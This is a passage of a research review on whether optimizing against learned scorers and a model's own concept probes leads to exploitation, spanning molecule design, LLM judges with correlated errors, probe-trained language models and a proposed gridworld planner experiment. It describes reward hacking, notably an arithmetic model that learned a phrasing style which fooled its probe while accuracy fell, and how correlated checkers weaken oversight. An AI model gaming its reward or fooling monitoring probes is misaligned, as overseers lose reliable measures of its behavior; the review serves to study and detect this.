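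Langevin and colleagues used held-out molecules as a baseline. At each stage of the search, they looked up the control scores of held-out molecules whose optimization scores were similar to those of the current molecules. From these control scores, they calculated the range that should contain 95% of the current molecules' control scores if the search had not changed the relationship between the two scores. The observed control scores never fell below this range.

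A test of a planner needs the same baseline. Suppose ordinary plans with a concept score of ten diamonds yield six diamonds on average. If a search finds plans that score ten and also yield about six, the shortfall is normal for that score. If they yield only two, the search has probably found errors that are rare among ordinary plans. The experimenter must measure the baseline on plans that weren't used to train the probe, or the normal shortfall will look too small.

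*Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) compares a learned score with the output of a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein. The correlation was strong on 500 held-out molecules. On optimized molecules it was still positive but varied much more between runs. As with Wang and colleagues' late-stage plans, a correlation can weaken just because the candidates are so similar. Comparing molecules that have the same score avoids this problem.

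The baseline undermines Renz and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledged. Their test was also lenient, because they compared averaged curves with a 95% range for individual molecules. An average could be well below its expected value and still fall within that range. The baseline also covers only scores that ordinary molecules reach. If no held-out EGFR molecule scores above 0.6, the held-out set can't show what control score to expect for an optimized molecule that scores 0.9.

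One response is to keep the search close to the training data. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) gave a score of zero to any molecule that was too dissimilar from the data behind each prediction. The resulting designs kept a chemical structure typical of known EGFR inhibitors, whereas without the rule the molecules drifted far from the training data as their predicted properties improved. The rule makes the baseline more relevant, but it excludes good molecules that are very different from the training data.

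Langevin and colleagues then repeated the experiment in two settings where the models agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they formed 64 pairs of similar molecules and split each pair between the two parts of the data. For JAK2, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and prevented the trees from drawing distinctions from only one or two molecules. In both settings, the three scores stayed close throughout the search.

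Langevin and colleagues also started the search from the held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database. Better agreement between the models may therefore not be the only reason the gap disappeared. The pairing is also a problem because two models trained on nearly matching sets of molecules are likely to agree about a new one even when both are wrong.

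### Errors that the models share

The molecules from these repeat experiments suggest that such shared errors were present. One search method produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. Langevin and colleagues considered them very unlike drugs, although the control scores had risen along with the optimization score. Nobody made the molecules, so it is unknown whether any would have worked.

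Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, explained mathematically why a control model can miss such errors. Let S be the average score that the trained model gives the optimized molecules, and T their true average. Let S∞ be the average score from a model of the same type trained on unlimited data from the same source. Then

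S − T = (S − S∞) + (S∞ − T).

The first difference comes from limited data. A second model trained on other data can help reveal it, because the two samples contain different chance patterns. The second difference remains even with unlimited data, because this type of model can't represent the truth exactly. A control model of the same type tends to share it.

Kajino and colleagues treated an existing model's predictions as the true values so that they could measure both differences. With 128 training molecules, the shared error was about twice as large as the error from limited data, so a control model would have missed most of the error. Its estimate of the rest would also be unreliable, because its own training data are limited. Kajino and colleagues proved that the resulting bias can be of the same order as the error being measured.

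A checker can miss most of the optimized model's mistakes if the two models' errors are correlated. Suppose a search proposes 1,000 molecules, of which 100 work. The optimized model and its checker each accept all 100, but each also accepts 180 of the 900 that don't work. If their errors are independent, the checker accepts 20% of the optimized model's 180 mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, it accepts 80%.

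| Approved by | Molecules that work | Molecules that don't work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized model alone | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| Both models, independent errors | 100 | 36 | 74% |
| Both models, correlated errors | 100 | 144 | 41% |

With correlated errors, the checker's approval raises the chance that a molecule works from 36% to only 41%. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing the checker by itself wouldn't reveal the difference. A rejection is still useful, because every molecule the checker rejects in this example fails.

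Shared errors can also hide the point where harder search starts to lower the true value. In the earlier example with traps, the planner's score climbed to 10 while the true value fell to zero. If the checker also gave every trap a 10, its scores would climb too, and the experimenter would conclude that harder search was helping.

*Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (2026) rescored its optimized molecules with two other kinds of model trained on the same data. Its method ranked first under all of them, which the paper interprets as robustness to the choice of model. The comparison tests whether the result depends on one kind of model, but all the models could have learned the same error from the data.

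Using different architectures doesn't guarantee that models' errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one dataset, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and developers differed. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability increases.

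Adding more checkers may therefore help less than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging how two sentences are logically related. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Under a standard formula, the average of n votes with the same correlation r between each pair is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, so nine votes are equivalent to two when r is about 0.44. At that correlation, no number of votes is equivalent to more than 2.3 independent ones.

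*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that a rule that treats judges as independent can keep making errors at a constant rate however many judges there are, even when every judge is better than chance. In those cases, a rule that accounts for the judges' dependence makes fewer errors as judges are added. To use such a rule, an experimenter has to learn how the judges' errors are related, which normally requires some cases where the truth is known.

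### Physical simulation and laboratory tests

A check is more likely to catch an error if it uses different principles from the original scoring method. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes a search that attaches long, flexible chains to a molecule. The chains touch the protein in more places, which raises the docking score but makes the molecule less useful as a drug. A second docking program that rewards contact in the same way would also score the molecule highly. The article recommends checking with physical simulations of how the molecule and the protein move.

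Simulations can be wrong too. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) used one to compare three designed molecules with a known EGFR inhibitor. The designs looked about as good as the inhibitor, with all four binding energies between −4.14 and −4.29 kilocalories per mole. These energies correspond to very weak binding, where it takes a concentration of about 0.8 millimoles per liter to occupy half of the protein. Useful drugs normally bind much more strongly. If the known inhibitor does too, the simulation is a poor check on the designed molecules.

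Researchers who design proteins have more laboratory results to compare with their models. They usually score designs with structure predictors such as AlphaFold2, which predict a protein's shape and give a confidence score for the prediction. In *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026), a search for small antibody fragments devoted 53% of its candidates to one framework because a structure predictor scored it highly. None of the resulting designs passed a check with a second predictor, which placed the fragment differently on its target. Renz and colleagues reported the same kind of disagreement between models. Without a laboratory test, the disagreement doesn't show which predictor was wrong.

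Laboratory tests have exposed bad designs that the predictors rated highly. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* reports that its first round of designs, coil-shaped proteins made of repeated units, performed poorly despite high AlphaFold2 confidence. In *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, proteins meant to bind to the COVID-19 virus failed, although AlphaFold2's confidence in their shapes was as high as for ten working binders. AlphaFold2 may have been right about the shapes, because the proteins probably folded as intended and a correctly folded protein doesn't necessarily bind.

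Optimization can rely heavily on what a network has learned and still find real solutions. The method in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) uses AlphaFold2's weights to generate proteins, and between 10% and 100% of them bound their targets in the laboratory, depending on the experiment.

Requiring several predictors to agree can reject designs that work. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied several predictors to proteins that a laboratory had already tested. The original designers hadn't used AlphaFold to filter these proteins, so the data show how the predictors behave before anyone selects designs with them. The top-scoring 1% from each predictor contained largely different sets of working binders. Only a small fraction of these binders appeared in several sets, so requiring agreement would have discarded most of them. This shows that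 the predictors miss different binders, but they could still give high scores to the same failures.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) combined three predictors and then tested the designs in two laboratories. It first tried the predictors on designs from *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a collection of 3,766 laboratory results. On a scale where 1 means every working binder ranks above every failure, the best single predictor scored 0.62 and the combination scored 0.66. The gain was small, perhaps partly because two of the three predictors were versions of the same model.

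AI agents then used the combined score to optimize and rank new designs. Neither laboratory knew how the agents had ranked the designs or saw the other's data. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Among the designs that the agents had ranked first, 49% bound, so the ranking was still informative after optimization.

The study didn't vary the search strength, so it can't show whether further optimization would have helped or hurt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 27% to 20% between two stages of the search, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 570 designs at each stage. Comparing three stages would require more designs than the whole study tested.

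## Training a language model on a probe of its own features

Drug designers usually score molecules with a model that is separate from the program that proposes them, but a language model's text can be scored using the model's own activations. Researchers train a probe on those activations, then train the model to write text that the probe rates highly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters.

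### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The researchers first had Gemma write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the factual claims, about 65 per answer, and checked them with web searches. It found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers trained two probes on these labels, one to find the claims in an answer and one to estimate the probability that a claim is a hallucination.

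If that probability is at least 70%, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct the claim and write a short response. In one answer, the trained model dated a blocked merger between Siemens and Alstom to 2005 instead of 2019, then retracted the claim by adding that it wasn't aware of a blocked deal in 2005.

Two more probes supply the reward. One estimates the probability that a correction is right, and the other estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing. Prasad and colleagues trained them on about 489,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions that Gemini had graded. They then trained Gemma by reinforcement learning for 360 steps. For each flagged claim, they compared 32 responses and made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

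The original Gemma also judges each response in words. An illegible response gets a reward of −0.2, and one that is too vague gets 0, whatever the probe's score. These rules exclude many responses that might otherwise exploit the probes, so the experiment tests the probes and the judges together. Repeating it without the judges would show how well the probes resist exploitation on their own.

### Reading the reward from a frozen copy

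During training, the researchers fed each response to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the reward probes to that copy's activations. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by changing the text it wrote. If it had found bad corrections that the original Gemma represented as good, the original concept would have failed under optimization. This setup is the relevant test for a planner whose concept stays fixed while it searches.

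Applying the probes to the model in training would instead test whether a concept keeps its meaning while the network learns. The model's weights keep changing, so its score could also rise because it had come to represent the same text differently. That question matters for Wentworth's proposal too, since he expected engineers to repeat the retargeting during training.

Goodfire's blog post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, argues that the frozen copy prevents the model from learning activations that fool the probes, because the training algorithm can't trace the reward back through them. After training, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. When the probes were used to choose among 32 responses, about 55% of the correctly flagged claims were fixed or properly retracted with either model's activations.

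Probes don't always transfer this well. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model trained on a coding reward, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The reward didn't use the probe, so a fixed probe can become less accurate even when nothing is exploiting it.

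### What the 58% consists of

The trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original on 999 new questions. To get this result, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote decided whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and the probes picked the best response that did so. The program inserted that response into the answer, and the model continued writing from there.

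| Set-up | Hallucinations per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model, nothing inserted | 17.5 |
| Original model, single responses inserted | 13.0 |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained model, best of 32 responses inserted | 9.6 |

The fall from 17.5 to 15.8 hallucinations per answer accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Training rewarded only the responses to flagged claims, so this improvement in the answers themselves was a side effect. The further fall to 9.6 accounts for 35 points. An early correction can stop the model from building on a mistake, and it may also make the model more careful. The last 13 points come from the inserted responses, which resolved about 3.1 of the 9.6 hallucinations but wrongly challenged about 0.9 true claims per answer.

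Much of this reduction doesn't depend on optimizing the reward. The original model had a total reduction of about 31% when the program flagged its claims and inserted its untrained responses. Training and best-of-32 selection together added the other 27 points. Before any insertions, the trained model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't improve just by saying less.

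### More training and more samples

Prasad and colleagues graded single responses from the model at several stages of training. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Training steps | False claims fixed | False claims properly retracted | Wrongly flagged true claims maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 37% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 5% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | under 1% |
| 180 | 12.4% | 31.9% | under 1% |
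| 300 | 13.5% | 42.8% | under 1% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 0% |

By step 60, the model had learned to retract far more often, while its corrections had become less successful. Retracting is easier because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The researchers had expected this and capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections. They also added a penalty that grew whenever retractions exceeded 40% of the total. The penalty probably explains the drop in retractions by step 96.

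The last column shows a flaw in the reward. The original model maintained 37% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged, but the fully trained model challenged all of them. The reward probes were trained only on responses to false claims, so they had no examples of a "correction" to a true one. Wrong flags were fairly rare, and the 58% figure is already net of this damage. With a less accurate flagging probe, the same behavior could have made the answers worse overall.

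Between steps 300 and 360, the share of false claims that the model corrected or retracted fell from 56% to 52%, and it fell for all three seeds. The designers' weighting may explain the fall, because the model was shifting from retractions to corrections, which could earn a higher reward, so the fall isn't clear evidence of self-exploitation. The published results also track the graded outcomes but not the probe scores, so they don't show whether the scores were still rising.

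Best-of-n sampling gives a cleaner test because the model's weights stay fixed. With the original model, the share of false claims fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% for single responses to 31% with 32 samples and 34% with 256, without starting to fall. However, Aouad and colleagues' results on reward models suggest that, with a scorer trained on this many labels, the outcome might not get worse until the number of candidates is far above 256.

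Prasad and colleagues found that in about 3% of answers with inserted responses, an early mistake disrupted the rest. In one, the user had asked about a real Supreme Court case. The model wrongly retracted the claim that the case existed, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said. The researchers attribute these failures to the insertions, which training hadn't prepared the model for. The failures aren't evidence that the model had learned to fool the probes.

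### The grader also supplied the labels

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final results with the same prompts and search tools it had used to label the probes' training data. Although the test questions were new, the grader was therefore not independent of the reward. The evaluation can detect where the probe differs from Gemini, but not where Gemini is wrong.

One graded example shows how such an error could spread. The trained model had cited a nonexistent 2010 study. In its correction, it said that the study did not exist and that numerous studies supported the general point, but it named none of them. Gemini counted this as fixed. If Gemini grades vague corrections too leniently, the probes will have learned to do the same, training will have encouraged vagueness, and the problem will not show up in the final grades.

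Gemini's web searches make it a better check than another probe on Gemma, because they bring in information from outside both models. Prasad and colleagues also checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, but did not report an error rate. A stronger check would have people grade responses from the beginning, middle and end of training without knowing which stage each came from. If they disagreed with Gemini more often about the later responses, the model would probably be learning to exploit Gemini's errors.

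The grader, Gemini, could at least detect a serious failure. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers asked Gemma to rate responses in words and used those ratings as the reward. Gemini found that the trained model hallucinated more than before. The researchers' explanation was that Gemma was poor at telling good responses from bad ones when asked, although its activations contained much of that information. Selecting among 256 samples by Gemma's ratings resolved only 22% of false claims, compared with 34% when selecting by the probes.

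The experiment has no control with a perfect scorer. Prasad and colleagues estimated that even a 300-step run with Gemini as the reward would cost at least $344,000 in search fees, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

### An arithmetic model that exploited its probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, ran a smaller experiment on a task where a program can check answers with certainty. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, and it scored a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one 98% of the time. They then trained the model with the probe's score as the only reward.

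| Training steps | Probe score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

This has the pattern of self-exploitation, with training in place of a planner's search. Another pair of runs serves as a perfect-scorer control. Both started from an earlier version of the model, whose first answers were 29% accurate, and trained it for 100 steps. Training on the exact check raised that accuracy to 55%, while training on the probe lowered it from 29% to 7%.

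The probe had learned to detect a style as well as correct arithmetic. In its training data, correct answers tended to follow phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". After the second probe-trained run, the style no longer predicted correctness. Every response contained at least three of seven features of this style, compared with 15% of responses from the model trained on the exact check.

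Using the same probe to pick the best of 16 finished answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less it influences training. But picking from 16 answers is also a weak search, and they didn't test whether accuracy would eventually fall if the probe chose from thousands.

The arithmetic result also casts doubt on Goodfire's explanation for its success. The arithmetic model's reward came from a copy of the model that the researchers updated to the latest checkpoint each round, and the training algorithm couldn't trace the reward back through the probe either. The model still found text that fooled the probe. Gemma may have avoided this because its probes had far more labels or because the judges rejected bad responses. It may also have been optimized less, since its learning rate was a tenth as large and the penalty for drifting from its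 earlier behavior had 20 times the weight. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change their result.

### Frozen and updated rewards

A model can learn to exploit a score even when the model that calculates it is frozen. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for certainty, measured by how far its next-word predictions were from treating all words as equally likely. When they calculated certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned, after about 100 steps, to append an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised its certainty score while its accuracy on the real problems collapsed. When they calculated certainty with the model in training instead, its accuracy remained stable.

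An updated reward can fail too. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) continued this kind of training on two other small models, and their certainty kept rising while their accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero. Certainty is a property of a model's output rather than a learned concept such as "correct", so these results are only indirect evidence about concept probes.

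*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed and updated probes. Both kinds read the activations of the model being trained, and the training algorithm could backpropagate the reward through them. The model's activations soon satisfied the fixed probes while its behavior stayed much the same. Training against probes that were updated on labeled examples after each step did change its behavior. An experimenter should therefore report separately whether the probe's weights are fixed, whether the model it reads is fixed, and whether training can backpropagate the reward through both.

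Checking the true outcome requires a measure separate from all of these. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a design similar to Goodfire's to discourage a model from presenting reasoning that is only for show. It keeps the copy and the probe fixed so that the standard for the reward doesn't change. But one of its measures of success is the same probe's reading, which would also improve if the model had merely learned to fool the probe.

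### Steering with increasing strength

Researchers can test a concept more cheaply by *steering*, the kind of edit that changed the Sokoban network's routes. If h is the list of activations at one layer and w is the concept's direction, steering replaces h with

h + αw,

where α sets the strength. The weights stay fixed, so an experimenter can try many strengths without retraining.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on two Gemma models with 500 concepts at each of several layers. One way to get the direction is to subtract the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it. The steered model then responds to ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. A separate language model gives each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score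 is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

Relevance fell steadily as the strength increased. The concept score rose and then fell when the researchers steered an earlier layer, but mostly kept rising when they steered later layers. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also finds that the overall score peaks at a moderate strength. Relevance and fluency can also drop sharply. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 on one model raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but cut the combined score for relevance and fluency from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04 and the concept score was still rising, because the judge detected the concept in text that no longer made sense.

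A judge that rated only the concept would have missed this failure. The overall score is weaker evidence, though, if researchers also use it to choose the strength, because it is then part of what they optimize. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and reporting results on the other half, but the same judge scored both halves.

Directions that detect a concept well can be poor for steering. In *AxBench*, linear probes detected concepts about as well as the difference of averages (0.940 against 0.942, where 1 is perfect), but their overall steering score was 0.098, compared with 0.239 for the difference of averages. Yeung and Ramaswamy found that pushing activations along the direction of their 98%-accurate probe changed accuracy no more than pushing along random directions, at least before they trained the model on the probe.

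Steering adds αw to the model's activations. If w has length 1, this raises the probe's score along w by exactly α, whatever the model goes on to write, so the increase is not evidence about the text. An experimenter could instead give the finished text to an unsteered copy of the model and apply the probe there. If that score kept rising after human readers had stopped seeing the concept, the network's representation of the concept would be inaccurate.

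Neither method involves internal search. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and the trained model may write high-scoring text without comparing alternatives. Steering changes the activations directly, so the model does not have to find a way to raise them. A strange result could therefore come from the training algorithm or from abnormal activations, and a planner with the same concept might never produce it.

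*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used an outside program to choose short action sequences for a simulated robot by how strongly they activated features inside the robot's control network. The chosen sequences had much higher feature scores than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four episodes, while the unmodified controller succeeded in all four. Choosing sequences by random features and choosing them at random each also succeeded in one of four episodes, so the results don't show that optimizing the meaningful features did any particular harm. Four episodes are too few to detect a moderate effect in either direction.

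## Combining the designs, and the limits of any such test

A full test of self-exploitation needs a learned search, a goal read from the system's own concept, a search strength that experimenters can vary, an independent check of the outcome, and a way to tell errors in the concept from errors in the dynamics. No published study appears to have all five. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) came closest with RP1, a network that learned to search inside existing world models.

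| Experiment | Learned search | Goal from its own concept | Search strength varied | Independent check | Concept and dynamics errors separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network (Mini and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sokoban network (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | Original goal only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wall planner (Tian and colleagues) | No | A goal image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
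| Drawer planner (Bakshi and Bose) | No | No, a separate scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimized cat images | No | Yes | Yes | Human viewers, in some studies | No dynamics involved |
| Optimized molecules | No | No, a separate model | Yes | Usually another model | No dynamics involved |
| Gemma trained on its own probes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, as the grader also labeled the training data | No dynamics involved |
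| Arithmetic model trained on its own probe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No dynamics involved |
| RP1 (Sommer and Schilling) | Yes | A goal image | Yes | Yes | No |

### The closest study

RP1 starts with a plan to do nothing and revises it eight times. Before each revision, a frozen world model predicts where the current plan leads, and a second network, the critic, estimates how many steps would then remain to the goal. RP1 receives the plan, the estimate and its gradient, which shows how changing each action would change the estimate. RP1 learned its own rule for using this information from training that rewarded plans with lower estimates.

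With LeWM as its world model, RP1 solved 92.7% of problems on Cube. The cross-entropy method solved 80% using the same critic and 1,000 times as many predictions, and doing nothing solves 56%. Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures and found that LeWM had predicted that the cube would attach to the robot's arm even when the grasp missed. They then retrained LeWM on RP1's attempts, and RP1 on the corrected model, which raised success to 95%. The same procedure raised success from 85.3% to 93.3% with another world model, PLDM. A learned search can therefore exploit errors in learned dynamics, much as the hand-written search did on Wall.

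This result does not meet the definition of self-exploitation used here, because success improved up to eight revisions and barely changed after that, with no turning point. One would also expect success to level off if the plan stopped changing.

If longer training had taught RP1 to exploit its critic, the way the researchers chose which version to keep would also have hidden the decline. They saved the planner and the critic at several points in training and kept the combination that did best in the simulator. In six of ten settings, they kept a planner from step 2,000 of a possible 12,000. They broke ties in favor of the shorter training run, so this doesn't show that longer training did harm.

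### Swapping the dynamics and the score

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of exploiting wrong dynamics can be converted into a case of exploiting a wrong reward. Behavior alone therefore can't always show whether the dynamics or the reward was exploited, so the experimenter has to swap out one or the other to find out. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) offers some theory for this, with separate terms for how much the dynamics and the reward each contribute to the error in an agent's expected return.

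Bakshi and Bose repeated the drawer task with learned dynamics, which completed the four combinations. Hard search with the perfect scorer returned 1,013, still more than the cloned policy. With a learned scorer, harder search cut the return from 842 to 650. The return fell about as much with the simulator, so the learned scorer caused the fall and the learned dynamics didn't make it worse.

It takes less work to rescore the candidate plans by their real results. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* with the last set of candidates from a short search. They measured how much worse the top-ranked candidate was than the best one, on a scale where 1 is as bad as picking at random. For JEPA-WM on PointMaze, using real results cut this loss from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the loss came from errors in the dynamics. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58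 to 0.53, so most of the loss came from the distance measure.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* finds a similar difference between tasks. With LeWM, replacing predicted results with real ones raised the rank correlation between the planner's score and the true outcome from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, but the correlation stayed near zero on Cube. The Cube result makes it less certain that the dynamics alone caused the failures Tian and colleagues found on that task.

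Experimenters should judge a swap by the choices it changes, not by how much prediction error it removes. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the same study, most of the error was common to all the candidate plans. In six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part of the error, which differed between plans, led to better choices than correcting the larger, shared part.

### A proposed experiment

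The following experiment is a proposal put together from these cases, and nobody has reported running it.

The agent lives in a gridworld with objects of many shapes and colors. Only blue hexagons are gems. A gem opens a gate when the agent puts it on a pedestal, and no other object does, so a world model has to distinguish gems from other objects to predict when gates will open. Each test maze contains three gems, nine other objects and a tray with nine squares. The agent has time to carry three objects to the tray. Some of the other objects are lookalikes, such as teal hexagons, whose combinations of shape and color never appeared in training. The experimenter fixes the list of lookalikes in advance.

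Some evidence suggests that lookalikes can attract an agent. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that headed for the nearest region resembling the goal in its representation, even when a shorter path led to the real goal. The study didn't vary search strength.

The agent has a learned world model and a learned planner that, like RP1, revises its plan a set number of times. Each goal is a direction in the world model's activations, and a plan's score is the reading of the predicted final state along that direction. The experimenter trains the planner on dozens of these goals, such as "key on the tray" or "red door open", but on none that involve gems. To retarget the planner, the experimenter replaces the goal direction with that of a gem probe. The training goals should be varied because an agent trained on one set of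 rewards may learn only reflexes for particular goals, as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* found in Craftax. The number of revisions should also vary during training, so that later revisions remain useful.

A probe's reading is a better score here than the distance to a goal image. Sommer and Schilling prove that two world models can both predict perfectly and still disagree about which of two goals is closer, because stretching the encodings in one direction changes the distances but not the predictions. A linear probe refitted to the stretched encodings can still give the same readings.

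The experimenter fits the probe to the number of gems on the tray, using states from ordinary play, and tests it on other mazes. A second probe, fitted to the raw picture, shows whether the agent's activations add information beyond what that probe can read from the picture. Every search starts from a plan that delivers one gem, so the gem count can go up or down. The planner is then allowed 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 revisions. At each setting, the simulator carries out the resulting plan from the same starting position and counts the real gems on the tray.

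Testing two or three search budgets would not be enough. Zhang and Li compared a small search with one about 28 times larger and found that success on Push-T rose from 12.5% to 67.4% when the agent followed a single plan. Success rose on Wall too, but Tian and colleagues, using a different set of trained weights, saw success on that task peak and then fall. Zhang and Li's comparison would have missed any peak between their two budgets.

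The experimenter repeats this procedure in four versions, combining either learned or true dynamics with either the probe's reading or the true gem count as the score. With true dynamics, the simulator produces the final picture and the agent's encoder turns it into activations. RP1 uses gradients, but neither a gridworld simulator nor a gem count supplies them, so this planner has to learn from scores alone.

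In the version with learned dynamics and the true gem count, the experimenter can't count gems directly, because the world model predicts a pattern of activations. The experimenter could decode the pattern into a map, but if the network doesn't distinguish teal hexagons from gems, the map won't either. A better way is to number the objects and train the world model to predict where each one ends up. The simulator's records then show which of the objects predicted to be on the tray are gems.

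### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows how the real gem count should change as the number of revisions increases. "Falls" means the count eventually falls, perhaps after a rise, and "rises" includes leveling off.

| Hypothesis | Learned dynamics, probe | True dynamics, probe | Learned dynamics, gem count | True dynamics, gem count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search exploits nothing | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
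| It exploits the probe or the concept | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| It exploits the dynamics | Falls | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| It exploits errors that do harm only together | Falls | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Long planning breaks the planner | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| The planner can't use the gem probe | Flat | Flat | Rises | Rises |

Turner's argument about thorough search predicts the second row. In the first four rows, the planner's own score should keep rising. If the score falls along with the gem count, the planner has lost a good plan rather than found an exploit. Tian and colleagues made this check on 82 problems that their planner had first solved and later failed, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time.

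Three more runs help interpret the four versions. In one, the planner spends the same number of revisions pursuing a goal from its training. If that also goes badly after 64 revisions, the problem is not specific to gems.

Another run replaces the gem probe with random directions. The planner will probably abandon the gem in its starting plan, because a random direction doesn't reward delivering gems. The resulting gem count is a baseline. If the count under the gem probe peaks and then falls to this baseline as the planner searches harder, the probe has become no more useful than a random direction. If the count falls below the baseline, the probe is steering the planner away from gems.

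The last run uses an outside program to attack the same probe. Three of twelve objects can be placed on nine squares in only 110,880 ways, so the program can score every arrangement. If three gems get the highest score in every maze, the probe has passed the hardest test these trays allow. If some arrangement of lookalikes scores higher and the learned planner still delivers gems, the planner's search has missed the exploit.

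Some results would remain ambiguous. A planner may do badly only because its search is too weak. In *IMWM* (2026), giving a planner the true dynamics made little difference on two tasks, and slightly worsened results on one of them, because its limited search still failed to find good plans. A gem count that levels off while the probe's reading climbs could be the ordinary optimizer's curse or the start of a fall that would only appear after 128 revisions. If the gem count falls in every version except the one with both the true dynamics and the true count, the dynamics and the probe are probably both faulty, but the pattern doesn't show which does more harm.

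### How many mazes it would take

Suppose a maze counts as solved if at least two real gems end up on the tray, and stronger search lowers the share of solved mazes from 70% to 60%. If each search strength is tested on separate mazes, the experimenter needs about 360 mazes per strength to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

Running both strengths on the same mazes is more efficient, because only the mazes with different results count. If d is the share of such mazes, the number needed to detect a 10-point fall is about

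n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.1²))² / 0.1².

If harder search loses 20% of the mazes and gains 10%, d is 0.3 and n is about 230. If it loses 15% and gains 5%, about 155 mazes are enough.

The experimenter also has to find the peak before testing for a fall from it. Using the same mazes for both would exaggerate the fall, because the best of several settings owes part of its score to luck. The experimenter should use one set of mazes to find the peak and a fresh set to test for the fall.

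Comparing versions takes more mazes than detecting a fall within one version. To show that the fall is 10 points larger with the probe than with the true gem count, the experimenter needs about 460 mazes, assuming that d is 0.3 in both versions and that their results vary independently. To show that two errors do harm only together, the experimenter must compare all four versions, which takes about 930 mazes.

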